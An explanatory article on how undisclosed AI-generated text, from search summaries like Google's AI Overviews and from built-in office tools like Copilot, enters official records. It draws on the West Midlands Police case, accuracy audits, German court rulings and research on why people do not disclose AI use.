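# Undisclosed AI text in official records: search summaries and built-in office tools

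## What undisclosed AI involvement means

Undisclosed AI involvement means that a language model wrote part of a document and nobody told the readers. The writer may have opened a chatbot on purpose, or the text may have come from a feature in a product they were using for something else, such as a search engine, a word processor or meeting software. This matters most in official records, because courts, councils and parliaments act on them and may later ask where a statement came from.

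In January 2026, a committee of MPs asked Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, why a police report cited a football match that had never taken place. He said an officer had found the match through a Google search, and told the committee, "We do not use AI" (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Six days later he wrote to correct himself. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that nobody had told him this before he gave evidence.

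### Language models and generative summaries

A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. To answer a question, it assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns British judges and their staff that a public chatbot returns the most likely combination of words rather than taking an answer from an authoritative database, so the result is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

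That calculation includes no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the facts. A sentence about a club's last visit to Britain calls for an opponent, a competition and a date, and a model can supply all three for a game that nobody played. The West Midlands report named West Ham United, the group stage of a European competition and 9 November 2023. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, by the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026), quotes a member of the force who called the sentence "an AI hallucination", a term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

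When a search engine uses a language model to answer a question, it looks up pages before the model writes. The best-known of these answers is Google's AI Overview, a passage that often appears above the search results. According to Google's explanation for website owners, the system retrieves relevant pages from the ordinary search index, and the model issues further queries. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds may lead to searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The system then generates an answer from the retrieved material and adds links to supporting pages. An AI Overview is one kind of generative summary, meaning text that a language model writes and that software displays above or beside search results, documents, emails or meeting recordings.

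A model writes the text of a generative search summary, while the older parts of a results page link to websites or quote them. A link leads to a publisher's page, which the user has to open to learn much. Like a generative summary, a "featured snippet" appears in a box near the top, but Google describes it as "a little piece of a website", so a person who copies it is quoting that site. The sentences in a generative summary may not appear on any website, because the model may have merged several pages or misread one. A person who copies them is quoting the model, even if every link below the summary leads to a respectable source.

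It is debatable how much the lookup reduces hallucination. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) claimed that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other language-model products might, because they show only information that good web results support. It also acknowledged that they can misinterpret a page or miss its context. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says they "can and will make mistakes". These statements are compatible because retrieval gives the model real source material, which should reduce outright invention, but the model can still misread it.

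According to the same help page, users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after a search they can select a "Web" filter that leaves only text links. People therefore receive generated text without having decided to use AI. This is an example of built-in AI, a generative feature inside a product that people use for another purpose. Office work has many such features. The judges' guidance mentions software that composes and summarises emails or transcribes and summarises meetings.

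"AI" covers more than generated text, so asking whether an office used it can produce misleading answers. Search engines have long used AI to complete half-typed queries. Lawyers use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from their choices and picks out relevant documents from a large set. Neither use necessarily puts a model's sentences into a document. A lawyer could therefore truthfully say that he used AI even if no model wrote any of the filing. A clerk who pasted in a generative summary might sincerely say she hadn't used AI, because she thought of it as a search. Cooke described Copilot as a "search tool" that uses AI. It is more useful to ask which words a language model wrote, and in which product.

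### When text becomes part of an official record

An official record is a document that an institution keeps or relies on as evidence of what it knew, decided or did. Legal definitions vary by country. In the United States, a federal record is recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and preserves, or ought to preserve, as evidence of its decisions and activities or for the information's own value. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies that definition to AI. Its main rule is that an agency's use of AI does not automatically create a federal record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memorandum to 21 August 2026.

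Under that rule, the status of generated text depends on what people do with it afterwards, including whether the agency relied on it in a decision, circulated it, or brought it into its own systems. A software-generated meeting summary is probably not a federal record if one employee keeps it to jog her memory, but it probably is if she sends it to colleagues or if it serves as the official account of the meeting. Similarly, a chatbot's answers to an employee's research questions are unlikely to be records if she never uses them, but likely to be if she saves them in an agency system and uses them in official business.

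The finished document can be a record that the agency must keep for years, even when the agency doesn't have to keep the material that would reveal the document's origin. The agency has not necessarily "received" a conversation that stays on an AI company's servers. Even where a draft or a query result does count as a record, the agency may be able to treat it as "intermediary" and destroy it once the final version exists. A report written with AI has the same retention period as any other report of its type, and the memorandum calls the fact that someone used AI "secondary". This is a sensible way to run an archive, but an agency can follow the retention rules and still be unable to show later which sentences a model wrote.

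### Four different failures

People use "undisclosed AI" for at least four situations, and they need different remedies.

The user may not know that AI was involved. A clerk might copy a date from the AI summary at the top of a results page and believe she is quoting a website. The chair of the Home Affairs Committee raised this possibility when she asked Guildford whether his officer had used "the AI function on Google". He could say only that he had been told it was a Google search. A duty to disclose does little in such cases, because the clerk does not know she has anything to disclose.

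Sometimes the user knows that AI was involved but does not say so. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot in West Midlands was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. People may keep quiet because they want to hide something, because nobody asked, or because the tool seemed too ordinary to mention. The published evidence does not establish which of these reasons applied. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff.

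In other cases the institution kept no evidence. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot a question with the history switched off, paste the answer into a briefing and close the window. The National Archives and Records Administration notes that some AI products let users turn the "audit trail" on or off. An audit trail is a type of activity log, which records who used which feature, when and on which file. Without a log, an investigator has to rely on people's memories or on the text itself. The text can be checked for watermarks (statistical patterns that software places in generated text) or run through a detector (software that estimates from the wording alone whether AI wrote it).

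Finally, the person who answers may not have seen the evidence that exists. Guildford (2026) told the committee in a follow-up letter that the results of the Copilot search had been emailed to one of the operation's commanders on 5 September 2025, four months before Guildford denied that his force used AI. He learned of the search three days after the denial. Better logging would not have helped him much, because the email already existed and someone needed to look for it and tell him what it contained.

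One incident can include several of these failures, as the West Midlands case did. Separating them still helps an institution decide what to fix. For example, training helps a clerk who mistakes a summary for a quotation, but it will not recover a chat that nobody saved.

### Disclosure and accuracy

Disclosure is a statement to the reader, or to an authority, that AI contributed to a document and how. It concerns where the words came from. Generated text can be right or wrong whether or not it is disclosed.

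Google's AI Overviews show that labelled AI text can still be wrong. Small print beneath each one warns that AI can make mistakes and advises the user to double-check. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reported that one Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in May 1986. The example accompanied an analysis by the company Oumi, which found about one in ten answers faulty, according to Popular Science's *Study*. Google disputes the analysis, arguing that the benchmark contained errors and that its questions did not resemble real searches. The one-in-ten figure is therefore uncertain, but the error about the museum does not depend on it.

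Some authorities accept undisclosed AI use when the text is accurate. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. It also sees no reason why lawyers who use AI responsibly should have to mention it, though this depends on context. Its guidance emphasizes that users must check an AI tool's output before relying on it, and that judges remain personally responsible for material issued in their name.

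That position is reasonable if a competent person has verified every statement and stands behind it, because the reader then gains little from knowing which program produced the first draft. But the reader usually cannot see whether anyone did the checking. The guidance itself makes an exception where checking is doubtful. Litigants without a lawyer rarely have the skills to verify legal information, so under the guidance, a judge who suspects that one of them has used a chatbot may appropriately ask about that and about any checks for accuracy.

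Errors also get into records without AI. According to the West Midlands report, the Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers around a match in Amsterdam, but they told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200. Guildford described the larger figure to MPs as a "professional assumption". Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements from the report and linked only one, the invented match, to Copilot. A month later the Home Affairs Committee cited confidential evidence that some key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam had also originated in a Copilot query. So finding one hallucination in a document does not show that AI caused the other mistakes or that a person wrote the rest.

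### Why institutions need to know the origin of a text

Readers give a statement more or less weight according to its source, and some professions have formal procedures for this. A chief inspector from West Midlands told the MPs that police call anything that might inform a decision "information" and reserve "intelligence" for material that someone has assessed. His colleague, an assistant chief constable, said that officers assess an item by looking for corroboration from other sources and giving it a handling code. An unchecked sentence from a language model is at best information, but once someone types it into a report alongside assessed material, it looks the same as the rest. The official who received the West Midlands report had asked for material "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". Cooke found that some of the report's content had bypassed the force's intelligence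 structure, and that the force had therefore not properly validated everything it relied on.

Knowing the provenance of a piece of text (which source or tool it came from, who used it and how people changed it) also helps editors correct mistakes. An editor who knows that a false date came from a particular website can check other claims from that site. If the date came from a model, the editor needs the prompt and the full answer, because other sentences from that answer may be elsewhere in the file. In a related example from the National Archives and Records Administration, an agency handling freedom-of-information requests may require staff to save the prompts they use to search its files with an AI tool, because the agency may later have to document the search in a formal declaration.

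Another duty is to answer questions truthfully, and here it matters what the speaker knows. Someone who says that nobody used AI makes a false denial if they know otherwise, and a mistaken denial if they are sincere but wrong. Any of the four failures can lead to a mistaken denial. The Home Affairs Committee in effect treated Guildford's statement as mistaken, concluding that he "did not intentionally mislead the Committee", but it did not excuse him. MPs had first asked him about AI on 1 December 2025, so he had five weeks to establish the facts before his second appearance, and by that day people inside the force already knew about Copilot. The committee called his failure to find out "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

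## How generated text travels from a search page or office program into a record

Generated text reaches official records in two main ways. People copy it from a search page, or an office program writes or rewrites it inside the document. Both can affect the same sentence, as in the following invented example.

A licensing officer at an English council is writing a report that councillors will use to decide the Ropery nightclub's application to stay open until 4 a.m. She wants a line about past trouble at the club, so she types "has the Ropery nightclub had any violent incidents" into Google. An AI Overview appears above the results: "The Ropery had two serious assaults in 2023, and police asked for a review of its licence." Beside it are links to a local newspaper and the council's own website. She copies the overview's sentence into her draft.

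Both linked pages are accurate, but the sentence is wrong because the model merged them. The newspaper reported one assault inside the Ropery and another at a taxi rank down the road. The council's page concerns a licence review at a different club with a similar name.

### From the query to the pasted sentence

After the officer presses Enter, Google's software determines whether to show an Overview. Google intends Overviews to appear when they add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in their quality. It tries to avoid showing them for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Google does not publish the exact criteria, so the officer can't know in advance whether her search will produce an Overview.

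Her query is risky because few people write about the safety record of a single local nightclub. Google uses the term "data void" for an uncommon search on which the web may hold little good material, and it acknowledges that such searches sometimes surface lower-quality information. It has made changes to limit Overviews on these searches, but if an Overview does appear, the model will have had few sources to draw on.

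The software then retrieves pages. Google can use a page in these features only if it has indexed the page and is allowed to show a snippet of it. The best evidence about the Ropery is in police incident logs and the council's own case files, which normally don't reach the model because they aren't on the public web.

The model's answer then appears under the heading "AI Overview". In May 2026, Google announced that it would put more links close to the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. That should make the answer easier to check.

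The heading that labels a search summary as AI-generated is separate from the answer, so an officer who copies one sentence into a record leaves out the heading and any small print. She may not have noticed the heading in the first place.

If she tries to be careful by adding a footnote, she may make things worse, because she will probably cite the newspaper whose link was next to the sentence. A reader then sees a respectable source cited for a statement it doesn't contain. When a council solicitor later quotes the sentence in a briefing for the committee, the solicitor can cite a report by a named licensing officer, which seems an even better source.

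### How often summaries appear, and how well their sources support them

The most detailed public measurements come from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected trending US searches across 19 subject categories. They entered 55,393 queries into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser with no search history each time. Whenever an Overview appeared, they saved it, the first page of results and the text of the pages it cited.

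Overviews appeared for 7,583 queries, or 13.7%, but the rate varied widely with phrasing. Questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. Of the 87 queries beginning with "has", like the licensing officer's, 70 produced one. Longer queries also produced Overviews more often. Just over half of the sample concerned sports, and many of those queries were short, so 13.7% probably understates how often an official who types full questions will see generated text. However, the rate for the Law and Government category was only 9.6%.

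The median Overview cited eight pages. The researchers compared these with the ordinary results using an existing website credibility score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines expert and public ratings. The cited sites averaged 0.732, and all the sites on the first page of results averaged 0.611. Much of the gap comes from social media, which accounts for half of first-page links but only about a seventh of Overview links. However, the first ordinary link averaged 0.777, slightly higher than the Overview's sources for the same queries. An official who used to open the first result and now reads the summary is therefore not getting information from better sources.

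If she scrolls down to the ordinary results, she may not find all the summary's sources there. On average, 29.8% of the websites that an Overview cited did not appear on the first page of those results.

For records, the most important measurement is how well the cited pages support the text. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the Overviews into single factual claims, about 13 per Overview, and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model sorted 98,020 claims into five groups.

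| Label | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague: the pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | The finishing time of the 2026 Oscars, where a source gave the time for 2025 |
| Ambiguous: the cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The release year of a film, which two sources dated differently |
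| Incorrect: a cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, where the sources describe a loop around it without entering orbit |
| Omitted: no cited page addresses it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available from a seller that no source mentions |

The last three groups add up to 11.0%. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had none of these unsupported claims, and in 2.7% the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. The credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the Overviews reflected them faithfully.

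The 11% figure is probably too high. The model's labelling seems sound, since two people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. But the researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. Even at 5%, an official who regularly copies sentences from Overviews will eventually copy one that the linked pages don't support.

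The audit measured only whether the cited pages support a claim, and a cited page can itself be wrong.

### Two errors traced to their source

In 2026, Pennsylvania had no statewide rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in court papers. A lawyer who searched Google that year for the state's rules could still get an AI Overview stating that, since August 2024, the state had required lawyers to disclose any use of AI in every court submission. Some judges had issued their own orders, and the state supreme court had adopted a rule that covered only court staff. Two bar associations had also issued an ethics opinion in 2024, which they described as advisory.

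Above the Law's *Google’s AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* recounts how Brian Alenduff, who maintains a tracker of legal AI rules, looked for the origin of the false claim. He believes it started in a blog post by Paxton.ai, a legal software company. The post described disclosure as a filing requirement and gave August 2024 as the date, and Google listed the post among the Overview's sources. A second company's website repeated the same language. Nobody has established whether that company copied the blog post or the Overview, but the mistake now appeared to have two independent sources.

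In the audit by Xu and colleagues, this claim would have counted as "clear" because a cited page contains it almost word for word. Opening the link would not have helped the lawyer much, because she would have found the same false statement there. To catch the error, she would have had to look for the rule itself on a court's website and notice that it was missing.

A reporter at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, had a similar experience with an entirely fictional website. After weeks of studying a Texas businessman, the reporter and colleagues believed he was struggling to fund a single oil refinery. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company he had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to its website, it had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world. The reporter briefly panicked about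 having missed a major business. Google's Overview then seemed to confirm the company's credentials. In response to a search for an award mentioned on the website, another Overview listed the company as a recent winner.

On further checking, the reporters found no trace of the executives online. The company's Texas phone numbers were dead, and other websites listed them for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The website's code still contained a message inviting its creator to request a missing feature in the "next prompt". The site's domain registration dated from the same year and led to Hostinger, a company that offers an AI website builder. The company existed as a legal entity, but everything on its website appeared to be made up. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it, and the reporters never learned who had created it or why.

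In this case one AI system had apparently written the source, and another had summarised it. Google told ProPublica that there might not be any high-quality information to show for uncommon search terms like these. This is the same data void problem that Google had described changes to limit a year earlier. The reporters caught the error because they already knew a lot about the businessman and had time to phone people on three continents, whereas an officer who needs one line about a nightclub has neither that knowledge nor that time.

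### Whether the statement belongs to Google or to the linked websites

When a search summary contains a claim found in none of its sources, it is unclear whose claim it is. In May 2026, a Munich regional court held that such a claim was Google's own (LG München I, 2026).

Two connected publishing companies brought the case. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", and those searches produced Overviews that began with "Yes". The Overviews accused the business of luring customers into subscriptions and frequently changing its name. They also linked the publishers to other companies that, according to a sworn statement, had no connection to them.

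The court treated this as Google's statement for several reasons. The model had written the answer in its own words, with a structure that none of the linked pages had. More importantly, none of those pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The court also noted that only Google could influence the algorithms. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusation.

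Google argued that the links showed users the content came from other websites, and that users know they must check AI output. The judges accepted that users could check, but held that this does not free the author of a false statement from liability. They compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The texts reproduced in the judgment do not include the small-print warning about mistakes, and the court found no hint in them that they might be unreliable.

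According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), this classification matters in German law because a search engine that just lists links is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court denied Google that protection and issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

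Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, reports that the Berlin judges saw Google as providing a technical framework and thought users understand an Overview as a summary of information from other websites. The decisions do not directly contradict each other, because the legal claims were different, but they rest on different assumptions about how readers understand an Overview. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have to settle the matter, since a higher court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

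The Munich court's description is more useful to record keepers. The court did not consider what happens when a public body repeats a false summary, but its analysis fits the sentence about the Ropery, which appears neither in the newspaper nor on the council's website. An accurate citation would name the Overview, the query and the date. The Berlin court's view depends on the reader seeing the label and links, which councillors reading the officer's report do not see.

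### Text from office software

Text generated in an office program may enter a record without anyone copying it. An assistant in a word processor can draft a paragraph directly into the document or rewrite an existing one. Grammar checkers from other companies do similar work as add-ins. Other features summarise a long email thread or a report, usually in a separate window from which the user copies what she needs. Meeting software can turn a recording into notes, which a clerk may edit into minutes.

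The features available to staff vary between institutions. Copilot's editing functions in Word, for example, are for people who have Microsoft 365 Copilot, and administrators control many of the settings. An institution therefore has to check its licences and settings to find out which generative features its staff had on a given day, because it can't tell from a program's name.

Administrators can add a notice to Copilot's chat window telling users that AI-generated content may be inaccurate, as HubSite 365's *Copilot* describes. Like the heading of an Overview, the notice is separate from the answer's text, so a person who copies the answer into a report does not copy the notice with it.

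Microsoft's help page for Microsoft 365 users describes visible or audible watermarks for images, video and audio that people create or alter with AI. It also describes metadata, information stored inside the file, which can record the AI model, the program and the time. The page does not list text among the types of content it covers. If the council used Copilot to turn the licensing report into an audio overview, the recording could include a spoken announcement that AI had generated it, but Microsoft describes no equivalent for a written summary of the same report.

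Even for other media, much of the marking is optional or incomplete. Microsoft's page for administrators, *Add watermarks to content generated or altered by using AI*, says that video and audio carry no watermark unless an administrator turns the policy on. Users decide whether to put visible watermarks on images. US government customers on Microsoft's special government services cannot use the video and audio policy, although their files are especially likely to become official records. The user page says that all three media get metadata, but according to the administrator page, Microsoft has so far added it only to images.

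Text edited with Copilot may keep a useful trace. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word* reproduces a Microsoft notice about a change that was due to reach all customers by early July 2026. When Copilot edits a document in Word on a Windows or Mac computer, it uses Track Changes, which marks insertions and deletions. The marks are visible by default, so a colleague who opens the draft can see which words changed. But people normally accept all changes before publishing, which removes the marks from the final version. Earlier versions and the software's logs may preserve more.

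In the licensing officer's case, a grammar add-in then highlights her pasted sentence as wordy and offers a replacement: "Two serious assaults at the Ropery in 2023 led police to seek a review of its licence." She clicks to accept it.

The edit shortened the sentence but changed its meaning by making the two assaults the cause of the request for a review. The Overview mentioned the assaults and the request without connecting them, and the causal claim doesn't appear on any website. The edit also makes the sentence harder to trace. A web search for the exact words will find nothing, and the sentence would no longer match a screenshot of the Overview, even if the officer had saved one. Tracked changes would show the edit, but not where the original sentence came from.

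The solicitor quotes the new version in her briefing, and the committee discusses it. The council's meeting software summarises the discussion as "Members noted the club's history of violence", and the clerk keeps that line in the draft minutes because it is a fair account of what people said. The committee approves the minutes at its next meeting. Anyone who later checks the basis for the line can trace it to the briefing and then to the licensing report, but no further, because the sentence there appears to be the officer's own.

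## Why people do not notice AI, or notice and do not say so

The licensing officer in the Ropery example put an AI-generated summary and a software-written edit into her report without mentioning either. She may not have recognised them as AI, or she may have known and kept quiet because admitting it would have harmed her in some way. Researchers have studied both explanations, though mostly outside government offices.

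### Whether people recognise AI in familiar products

The polling company Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 US adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, but 99% reported using at least one of six common products that contain AI. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without knowing it.

The Gallup survey mainly shows that people don't apply the word "AI" to software they already use, not that two-thirds of people would fail to recognise a generative summary. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025) lists navigation apps, social media feeds and virtual assistants among the products in the survey. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is broad enough to cover a route planner.

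Other surveys asked about search summaries directly. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered six countries, including the UK and the US. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* and, later, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Sample | Question | Yes | Not sure |
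|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | About 2,000 people in each country, June–July 2025 | Whether they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week | 54% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,153 US adults, August 2025 | How often they come across AI summaries in search results | 65% (at least sometimes) | 13% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Whether they "ever read artificial intelligence (AI) summaries" at the top of search results | 60% | 10% |

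Between 10% and 19% of people were unsure, but the share who fail to recognise summaries could be higher, because someone who mistakes a summary for a quotation from a website would probably answer "no" or "rarely". In the August 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they often saw AI summaries, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may search differently, or they may see summaries without recognising them.

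All three surveys relied on people's memories, so they could not measure how many users notice the "AI Overview" heading. Xu and colleagues write that Overviews reach more than two billion users who "may not realize" that AI generated the answers. That is plausible, but their audit examined search pages and did not test users.

### How often people open the sources

Browsing records give better evidence of what people do after they see a summary. In March 2025, 900 US adults let researchers track their web browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, identified 68,879 distinct Google searches in these records. When they reran the searches in April, about 18% produced an Overview.

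People clicked on a source cited in an Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with an Overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center checked only the first three links in each Overview, and some Overviews may have changed between March and April. However, when a link appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the Overview, which would raise the 1% figure.

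It is less certain that Overviews cause people to click less. They appear more often for questions, which people may be able to settle without opening a page. The difference in clicks remained after the researchers controlled for the form of the query and individual users' habits, but the study was not an experiment. The participants also used their own devices, and an official preparing a report may check more carefully than someone looking up a film at home.

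People say they click through to the sources much more often than this. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often did, and another 37% said they sometimes did. The institute considers these answers broadly in line with tracking data, but it is hard to see how they could be if only one visit in a hundred leads to a click.

 A colleague who sincerely says that she always checks the links may therefore be overestimating how often she does.

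People can also click on a source without checking the answer against it. Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they regularly clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use the links to read more about a topic rather than to verify the answer. People may also trust the answers more because they have clicked through and found that the sources agree.

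### Two meanings of "using AI"

Most people do not think of a search engine or word processor when they hear "AI". Gottfried and colleagues asked people what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 3% named search engines and 1% named writing and editing.

People may take "AI" to mean only a product they open, such as ChatGPT, and not AI built into other products. In the same survey, 49% of adults said they "ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", but 60% said they read AI search summaries. Even if every chatbot user also read summaries, about 11% of adults would read them without using a chatbot. These people could truthfully say they don't use AI if they took the question to be about chatbots.

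Suppose a councillor asks the licensing officer whether she used AI to write her report. She thinks of ChatGPT, which she has never opened, and says no in good faith. If he asks whether any of the wording came from a search summary or a writing assistant, she remembers using both and says yes.

Product names add to the confusion. Microsoft launched its Bing Chat chatbot in 2023, renamed it Copilot later that year, and also uses that name for the assistant in Word. Microsoft has switched between Copilot names and "AI Overviews", Google's term, for generated answers in its search engine, Bing. Someone who reads a generated answer in Bing may therefore say, truthfully, that she has never opened Copilot. If she calls it an AI Overview, a colleague may assume that she used Google and search the wrong company's records.

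Many people don't know the names of AI tools. According to the Reuters Institute, only about 45% of people in the UK and the US had heard of Copilot in mid-2025, and fewer than 30% had in France, Japan and Argentina.

The institute also found that 47% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. Copilot use hardly varied with age, probably because Microsoft builds it into products that people of all ages use. A manager who assumes that only younger staff use AI is likely to overlook older staff who use Copilot.

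### The cost of admitting AI use

People who do recognise AI have a reason to keep quiet about it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on how people react when someone discloses AI use, including a scenario about a teacher who used AI for grading. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes the experiments as preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

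The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosure reduced trust every time, even when the person said that AI had only proofread the work. The university puts the number of participants at over 5,000, while Dibia puts it at more than 3,000. In reading notes on the article, Glessmer (2025) compares the result to declaring conflicts of interest, where openness can also backfire.

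LeeYouk (2026) notes in *Unspectacular Feed* that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. An employee who discloses AI use only because a rule requires it can therefore still expect to lose some trust.

Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They analysed written interviews and then ran an experiment with a hypothetical scenario. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less normal, which made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann warn that this can encourage concealment and penalise people who follow the rules, even when their work is just as good.

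*Feeling iffy about generative AI*, a study of journalists' disclosure of AI use, found negative effects for every type of disclosure, but their size depended on readers' political position, attitudes towards AI and knowledge of it. It is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI use becomes more common.

A councillor who learns that the sentence about the assaults came from an unchecked search summary should trust it less. But an officer who has verified every statement may lose a similar amount of trust by disclosing AI use. A more detailed disclosure might help readers tell the two cases apart, but it would not necessarily preserve their trust in the writer. According to LeeYouk's review of earlier research, detailed disclosures in news articles led readers to check sources more often, but also reduced their trust.

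### When silence pays

People who disclose AI use face a disadvantage that those who stay silent avoid unless they are found out. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice mathematically for people who publish on platforms such as YouTube. In the model, a creator can avoid AI, use it and disclose it, or use it and conceal it.

Let *v* be the value of AI-made work when the audience doesn't know its origin. Once the work carries an AI label, the audience values it at only a fraction *f* of that amount. If the creator conceals the AI, the platform detects it with probability *β*. The audience then applies the same discount as for labelled work, plus a further discount *k* for the breach of trust, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. Production costs and the platform's percentage are the same whether or not the creator discloses, so the comparison comes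 down to:

- Disclose: *fv*
- Conceal: *β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v*

For example, suppose that a piece of work is worth 100 without an AI label and 60 with one. Wu and colleagues illustrate their model with a detection rate of 0.6 and a trust discount of 0.8. With those values, the concealed work is worth 48 if the platform detects the AI and 100 if it doesn't, for an average of 68.8. This is more than the 60 it is worth with disclosure, so concealment is the better choice. A penalty of 20 for detected concealment lowers the average to 56.8, which makes disclosure better.

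If nobody checked, the creator who concealed their use of AI would keep the full 100. An officer whose employer never examines how staff produce their reports is in much the same position.

In this model, creators with the most hostile audiences tend to avoid AI, while those with tolerant audiences disclose it. The creators who conceal it are those in between, who have the most to gain from hiding it. Mandatory disclosure reduces creators' total profit, even when it benefits the platform.

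Officials do not earn advertising revenue, so these results do not carry over exactly to a council. The model also covers only people who know they have used AI, so it excludes a clerk who mistakes a summary for a quotation. But officials who write reports do face a choice between a certain loss if they disclose and an uncertain one if they stay silent. In a summary of their experiments for the University of Arizona, the researchers say that being found out later erodes trust even more than disclosure does, so an official who stays silent is relying on nobody finding out.

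### What readers and writers think needs disclosing

Writers may also stay silent because they think there is nothing worth disclosing. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 US adults one hypothetical scenario each, in which they either had written a text with AI or were reading such a text. Participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

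Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of answering yes. This figure compares odds, not shares of people, so if 80% of readers wanted disclosure, for example, about 45% of writers would.

The gap depended heavily on how much the writer directed the AI. The 79.7% figure applies to scenarios in which the writer gave it little direction. When the writer directed it towards a specific goal, the study's published coefficients imply almost no gap, because readers became less likely to want disclosure and writers somewhat more likely to offer it. Readers and writers therefore disagree most about text that a writer simply accepts from the software, as the licensing officer did when she copied the Overview and clicked on the grammar suggestion.

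Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may take too much credit for work they did with AI, and that they may come to see AI as part of the infrastructure when it is built into their writing software. An officer might know that her word processor contains AI but not think it worth reporting, much as she wouldn't report using a spellchecker.

Participants distinguished between kinds of help. Among readers, the odds of wanting disclosure were about 2.6 times as high when the writer had copied AI text with little editing as when the writer had used it only for reference. The odds were roughly half as high when the writer could have produced comparable work alone. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference, although the scenarios covered things like job applications, tutorials and stories rather than official records.

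### Whether minor help needs disclosing

There is a reasonable case for not disclosing minor help, because a label that says only "AI was used" can make readers think that AI wrote everything. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to adapt magazine images to a page layout. The creator considered these edits too minor to disclose and worried that viewers would assume AI had generated the entire post and scroll past it. LeeYouk also cites research linking readers' scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had written the whole article.

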